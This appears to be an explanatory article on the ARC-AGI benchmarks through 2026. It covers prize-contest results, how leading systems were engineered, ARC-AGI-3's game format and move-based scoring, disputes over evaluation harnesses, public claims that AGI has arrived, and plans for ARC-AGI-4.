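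Hidden tasks protect against a model that has memorised the answers, but much less against one that has trained on many public tasks that closely resemble them. Such a model scores well on both sets, so comparing the two scores won't expose the problem. Knoop thought this was happening to both versions of ARC-AGI, although he also credited reasoning models with some real ability to adapt. He proposed a new format, which became ARC-AGI-3.

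### Accuracy by engineering, efficiency by science

In December 2025, Knoop said that an accuracy gap and an efficiency gap still stood between AI and the Grand Prize. He thought closing the accuracy gap mostly needed engineering, while the efficiency gap still needed "science and ideas". The joint technical report of January 2026 repeats this almost word for word, so it was the foundation's position as well as his own. In his review, Poetiq's score of 54% was 31 points short of the target, and its cost of $31 a task was over 70 times what the contest allowed.

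He was soon proved right about accuracy. In March 2026, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* described both older benchmarks as effectively saturated, largely because of the software people had built around the models. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

The 2026 Kaggle contest tested the claim about efficiency. The foundation had announced that it would be the last one for ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* page listed $700,000 in prizes, including a $275,000 Grand Prize and a $150,000 bonus. On 4 December 2026 the foundation announced that four teams had passed 85% on the private set. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%, and Tufa Labs came second. The winning systems ran offline, and their code is open to anyone.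 EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) calls Chen's award the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize.

So within a year the best score under the contest's limits had risen from 24% to 91%. More generous hardware does not explain the rise, since *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) describes the same limits for both years: at most 12 hours on four L4 graphics processors, a modest data-centre type. If "efficiency" means cost per task, the gap that was supposed to need new science had closed, either because someone had found the missing idea or because engineering had been enough.

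### How one top system worked

Simon Frieder published an account of his entry, *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 &amp; 3 Agents* (2026), on the day of the results. It reports a score of 87.22% on the public leaderboard, which used the semi-private set, so the score is not directly comparable with Chen's.

Frieder started from Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open language model. Several copies work on each puzzle as independent coding agents, each writing and testing a program for the rule in its own workspace. A refiner step then inspects the agents' solutions and revises the proposed output grids.

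Fitting all this onto the contest computer was harder. Frieder gives the model's size as 176 billion parameters (Nguyen and Trinh give 125 billion). At the usual 16 bits each, 176 billion parameters take up 352 gigabytes, but the computer's four processors have only 96 gigabytes of memory in total. The model is a "mixture of experts", meaning each layer contains hundreds of small sub-networks and uses only a few for any one token. Frieder removed some of these experts and stored the rest at three bits per parameter. At that size, even all 176 billion would take up only 66 gigabytes. He then trained the compressed model to imitate the original, which recovers some of the lost accuracy.

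Speed also mattered, because an agent that writes and tests code produces a lot of text. Frieder moved part of the model's record of earlier text into the computer's ordinary memory, and preserved each agent's session while its code ran so that the model did not have to reread everything. He also trained a helper model to guess the next few tokens, which lets the large model check several at once instead of producing them one by one. One of his final submissions used weights improved by reinforcement learning. He concluded that top performance came from combining many such choices rather than from any single component.

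### A new idea or accumulated engineering?

Nguyen and Trinh's experiments, which included 189 runs on the semi-private tasks, give a better sense of how much each ingredient contributes. One of their models was Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller general reasoning model that the foundation had measured at 42.4% with no time limit, for $0.45 a task. That is far above NVARC's winning score, so better general models accounted for much of the year's progress.

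Nguyen and Trinh first got only 26.8% from this model under the contest's time limit, which allowed about 62,000 tokens per test input, enough for one long attempt but not two. They then capped the length of each attempt, gave every input a first attempt before any got a second, and had the model write a program after each answer to check it against the examples. The score rose to 44.0%, mostly because of these changes in procedure rather than extra training. No version trained on the 95,993 synthetic puzzles they had built for the NVARC model beat one trained on 1,920 real tasks.

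Nguyen and Trinh reached 56.7% with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Frieder reached 87.2% with the same base model and hardware on the same hidden tasks, so his agents, compression and additional training added about 30 points. That is a very large effect for engineering, and neither of the main parts, revising programs and compressing models, was new. Frieder's system is only one of the top entries and not the winner, but it shows that a team could pass 85% without the kind of breakthrough Knoop had called for.

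The argument for new ideas relies on much smaller systems. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a solver with no neural network, which searches for the program that best compresses a puzzle. It solved 13.33% of the public evaluation tasks at $0.000035 each, over 5,000 times cheaper than NVARC. Combined with NVARC's system, it scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. That is only about 2.6 points above the 28.96% average that Nguyen and Trinh measured for NVARC's released model alone, and repeated runs of identical versions of that model varied with a standard deviation of about two points.

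Knoop can still reasonably defend his claim about efficiency. Cost per task covers only the run, not the computation and enormous quantity of text that went into training Qwen, and Chollet's definition of intelligence divides by that kind of prior experience. On that measure, a compressed Qwen that scores 87% may be no more efficient than the models that failed in 2025. Faisal mentions, in a single line, a result that is more interesting for Knoop's argument. A model of 76 million parameters, about a fiftieth the size of NVARC's and trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard.

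## ARC-AGI-3 and the foundation's test for the arrival of AGI

ARC-AGI-3, the new format Knoop had proposed, came out on 25 March 2026. It is a collection of small turn-based video games that come without instructions, rules or a stated goal. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives scores of 100% for people and 0.26% for the leading AI systems.

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. On each turn the player can press one of up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing happens between turns, so quick reactions don't help. Suppose a made-up game opens with a blue square, an orange square and two gaps in a wall. By pressing a few keys, the player learns that they control the blue square and that the orange one moves in mirror image. The player has to guess, without being told, that the gaps matter, then find a route that brings each square to a gap. The next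 level adds a tile that turns the mirroring off.

The foundation's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), lists four abilities these games require: exploring, working out how the game behaves, choosing a goal, and planning. The older puzzles mostly tested whether a solver could work out a rule from examples it was given.

Knoop thought models had previously been trained on puzzles much like the hidden ones. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation published only 25 games and kept 110 hidden, half semi-private and half private. The public and hidden games have little overlap in how they work. The designers also ruled out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go".

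### Scoring by the number of moves

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. For each level, it ranks the people who completed it by how many actions they took. The upper median, such as the third-best of five, becomes the human baseline. An AI system that completes the level gets this score:

> level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)², with the ratio capped at 1.15

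If the baseline is 20 actions, a system that finishes a level in 25 actions scores (20 ÷ 25)² = 64%, and one that finishes in 40 scores 25%. Only actions count, not the time the system spends thinking between them. The official test stops a system at five times the baseline, here 100 actions, so the lowest possible score for a completed level is 4%. A cap on each level's score keeps one lucky shortcut from distorting the result. The paper's text gives this maximum as 115%, but its formula squares the capped ratio, which makes it 132%.

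Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level, which is deliberately easy, carries 1/15 of the score and the last carries 5/15. A system that completes the first three levels as efficiently as people, but no more, scores 6/15, or 40%. One that finishes the whole game in twice as many moves as people scores only 25%. A system can therefore score low despite completing many levels slowly, though there was little such slow success at launch. A system that completed only the first level of every game, at the slowest pace allowed, would have scored about 0.27%.

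As with ARC-AGI-2, the human score of 100% comes from how the foundation selected the games. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimated from the foundation's gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48%.

### From 0.26% to 100% in eight months

The foundation has reported scores with two kinds of harness, the software that controls a model's inputs, memory and actions. The table combines figures from ARC Prize's *Results* page and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and from Faisal.

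| System | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading systems at launch | March | 0.26% | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | not reported |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

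The technical paper gives a slightly higher launch score, 0.50% for Claude Opus 4.6. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* lists scores below that for the next models, 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7.

Skill at the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 did not carry over to the games in ARC-AGI-3, so the new benchmark was measuring something the old one had not. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, while Opus 5 scored slightly lower than GPT-5.6 on ARC-AGI-2 and almost four times as high on ARC-AGI-3.

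Eight weeks after GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra scored 55 points higher with the same harness. According to ARC Prize, Astra wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state of play. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Astra scored 38.6% for $48,090 at medium reasoning effort and 62.7% for $26,098 at maximum effort, which cost less because it needed fewer moves. Both runs exceeded the $10,000 limit in ARC Prize's testing policy.

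Some of that rise may have come from practice. According to the technical paper, developers could train a model on many computer-generated games that resemble the benchmark, and testing on hidden games, like testing on hidden puzzles, may not reveal such training.

### What the model remembers between moves

The standard harness carries a model's reply and the record of earlier moves into the next turn. It discards the private reasoning that produced the reply, so a model can keep a plan only by writing it into the reply. When the record exceeds 175,000 characters, the harness also drops the oldest part.

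OpenAI objected to this on 29 July. Its engineers had noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol was working out each game afresh on every move. They turned on two settings that ChatGPT and the company's coding agent, Codex, already used. One retains the model's private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material instead of dropping it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens.

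The Decoder reported that this beat Opus 5's 30.2%, but Opus 5 earned its score on the semi-private games. The difference is hard to adjust for because the foundation has contradicted itself about which set is harder. Its technical paper describes the hidden games as significantly more difficult, but its testing policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones.

The foundation wanted a plain, common setup so that it could measure the model, not the ingenuity of the people who wrote the software around it. Its technical paper described a harness from Duke University, developed on a few public games, that let a model search its own history with code. On a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. On another game, it scored 0% both ways. The harness had helped with some games but had not made the model better at games in general.

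That argument applies to software built for the benchmark, but OpenAI's settings were not built for it. According to The Decoder, Chollet said general-purpose settings were fair if every customer could use them, and that differences between companies were acceptable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported." The foundation now tests some models both ways. Its Provider Adapter harness uses each company's own system for preserving reasoning and compacting long conversations.

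TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter, 34 points above its best standard score. At that setting there should be little private reasoning to preserve, so much of the adapter's benefit probably came from keeping a better record of the game.

TNW also admitted spreading a bad comparison between Astra's 99.9% in the adapter and Sol's 7.8% in the standard harness. The forum commenter intenex noticed that the scorecard making this comparison included an estimate that Sol would have scored about 30% in the adapter.

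The adapter score is the better guide to whether Astra can learn a new game as efficiently as a person, because human testers remembered what they had been thinking a minute earlier and the foundation's policy is to test people and machines in the same way. The standard harness is still useful for comparing companies, and it shows how well a model takes notes when it has to. By November the best models were taking notes fairly well.

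### The offline contest

The games also had their own track in the 2026 Kaggle contest. Tufa Labs won it with a score of 72.56%, Faisal reports, and the $700,000 Grand Prize went unclaimed. According to ARC Prize, Tufa had also come first in a mid-year round with "The Duck", a small open model that plays by writing and running Python.

Frieder, whose ARC-AGI-2 system used a compressed Qwen model, entered the same model in ARC-AGI-3 and reached 75.56% on the public leaderboard, using one graphics processor for nine hours. His agents test a guess about the rules with a short batch of moves. They save confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files, so these remain available when the model's working memory fills up. The system does not train on the test games.

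Frieder's agents work out the rules of games they have never seen, drawing only on the model's context and its own notes. It is difficult to describe this without the word "learning", though in a 2024 argument with Labenz, Knoop thought that was probably the wrong word for what a language model does with examples in its prompt.

Alexis Fox and co-authors won first place in the paper track for giving a model a complete history of its game and letting it search that history with code. Fox was also the first author of the Duke work that the foundation had used as a warning in the spring. The award is consistent with the foundation's earlier prediction that the most general harness ideas would eventually become part of the models companies sell. OpenAI's compaction also addresses the problem of memory.

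### The rule for recognising AGI

The foundation defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Nobody can test every skill, so it uses a more practical rule, which ARC Prize (2025) set out when it launched ARC-AGI-2. Under this rule, AGI has arrived when nobody can find any more tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI.

One such task is enough to show that a system is not AGI. Passing a test shows only that the system has closed the gap that test measured, because someone may still devise another task that it fails. The rule can't be used to predict when AGI will arrive, since a score on one benchmark doesn't show how many other gaps remain. It also depends on how hard people look for tasks that the system fails. If the designers ran out of money or ideas, the gap would appear to be zero even if it wasn't.

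Astra's adapter score met the foundation's standard for beating ARC-AGI-3, at least on the semi-private games. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement quotes Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, as accepting that the model had effectively reached human parity on the benchmark. But the foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI, and Knoop said there was not yet enough evidence to call it that, according to TNW.

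Their caution follows from the rule. But by the autumn of 2026 the best models had roughly matched or beaten people on all three of the foundation's benchmarks, so the foundation had to find a new task that was easy for people and could show that a system is not AGI.

The day after ARC-AGI-3's launch, posters in the forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions* were already discussing a prediction that Chollet would dismiss high scores as gaming the test and then release ARC-AGI-4, and that this cycle might continue for 25 years. One poster, firestar464, replied that Chollet had never suggested otherwise. After Astra, intenex argued that a model that saturates the most famous test of AGI is effectively AGI.

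Since 2024 the foundation had called beating ARC-AGI necessary but not sufficient for AGI. It had not promised that passing one of its tests would amount to AGI, so the charge that it moved the goalposts is unfounded. A measure of the remaining gap has to change as the gap closes.

The objection is stronger against the word "easy". The technical paper reports that people take about 30 seconds on an ARC-AGI-1 task and 300 seconds on an ARC-AGI-2 task. Successful attempts at an ARC-AGI-3 game took a median of 8.1 minutes, though a game contains several levels and so isn't directly comparable with a single puzzle. Still, if OpenAI's 48% is right, the average tester failed or was slow on much of the benchmark. As the tests get harder for people, they become a worse measure of the gap the foundation set out to close.

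How long each test lasted is more informative than any single score. ARC-AGI-1 lasted five years, ARC-AGI-2 about one, and ARC-AGI-3 less than six months if results obtained with the adapter count. The foundation keeps finding new gaps, but AI companies are taking less time to close each one.

### The claims that AGI is here

Others were less cautious in September. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, declared that "AGI has arrived." Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there." On launch day he said, "Welcome to the AGI era." Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, reads that line as a claim about history, not a measurement. OpenAI did not officially declare that AGI had arrived.

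The AGI Society, a research association, pointed out that neither man had named a definition or a test. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed, from Turing's imitation game to a list of ten tasks by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who would count success at eight as strong evidence of generality. Many of these tests had not been tried directly on Astra, including Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a machine must walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. Most adults could do that, but the three ARC benchmarks give no evidence about whether Astra could.

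Brockman has a better case under the economic definition that OpenAI popularised, though the figures collected by the AGI Society are inconclusive there too. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, but 41.4% on AutomationBench.

Chollet had forecast AGI for about 2030 or the early 2030s. After Astra, he said that progress was twice as fast as he had predicted and brought his forecast forward, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026). Knoop's comment on Astra addressed evidence rather than dates. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, instead bases its forecasts on the automation of AI research. In November 2026 it gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

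### ARC-AGI-4 and invention

The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will test what the organisers call the "invention gap", with tasks that require coming up with new ideas rather than applying known ones. Case and Danger describe its subject as open-ended innovation. A year earlier, Knoop had described machines capable of paradigm-shifting innovation as science fiction.

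By then AI had helped to settle famous open problems. The organisers cited OpenAI's proof for the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe a fluid under an outside force, and Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude as evidence that AI can work exhaustively through a problem once someone has formalised it. In their view the proofs required the same goal acquisition, planning, memory and exploration as ARC-AGI-3. By that account, the proofs do not show that AI has crossed the invention gap.

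The distinction is reasonable, but the proofs probably do not fall so neatly on one side of it. Riemann posed his question in 1859, so no machine had to invent it. But answering it probably did take invention, because generations of mathematicians had failed with the ideas they had. If one of them had succeeded, few people would have called the work an exhaustive search. It is less clear how much of the invention was Claude's, since Alpöge worked with it. The proofs are at least strong evidence against the broad claim that AI can only apply known ideas.

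ARC-AGI-4 will therefore need a narrower target, and under the foundation's rule it must be easy for ordinary people. Many people could invent a playable new game for a child, though most can't prove theorems. If models that help prove the Riemann hypothesis fail at a task like that, the foundation will have found another gap between what people and AI can do.
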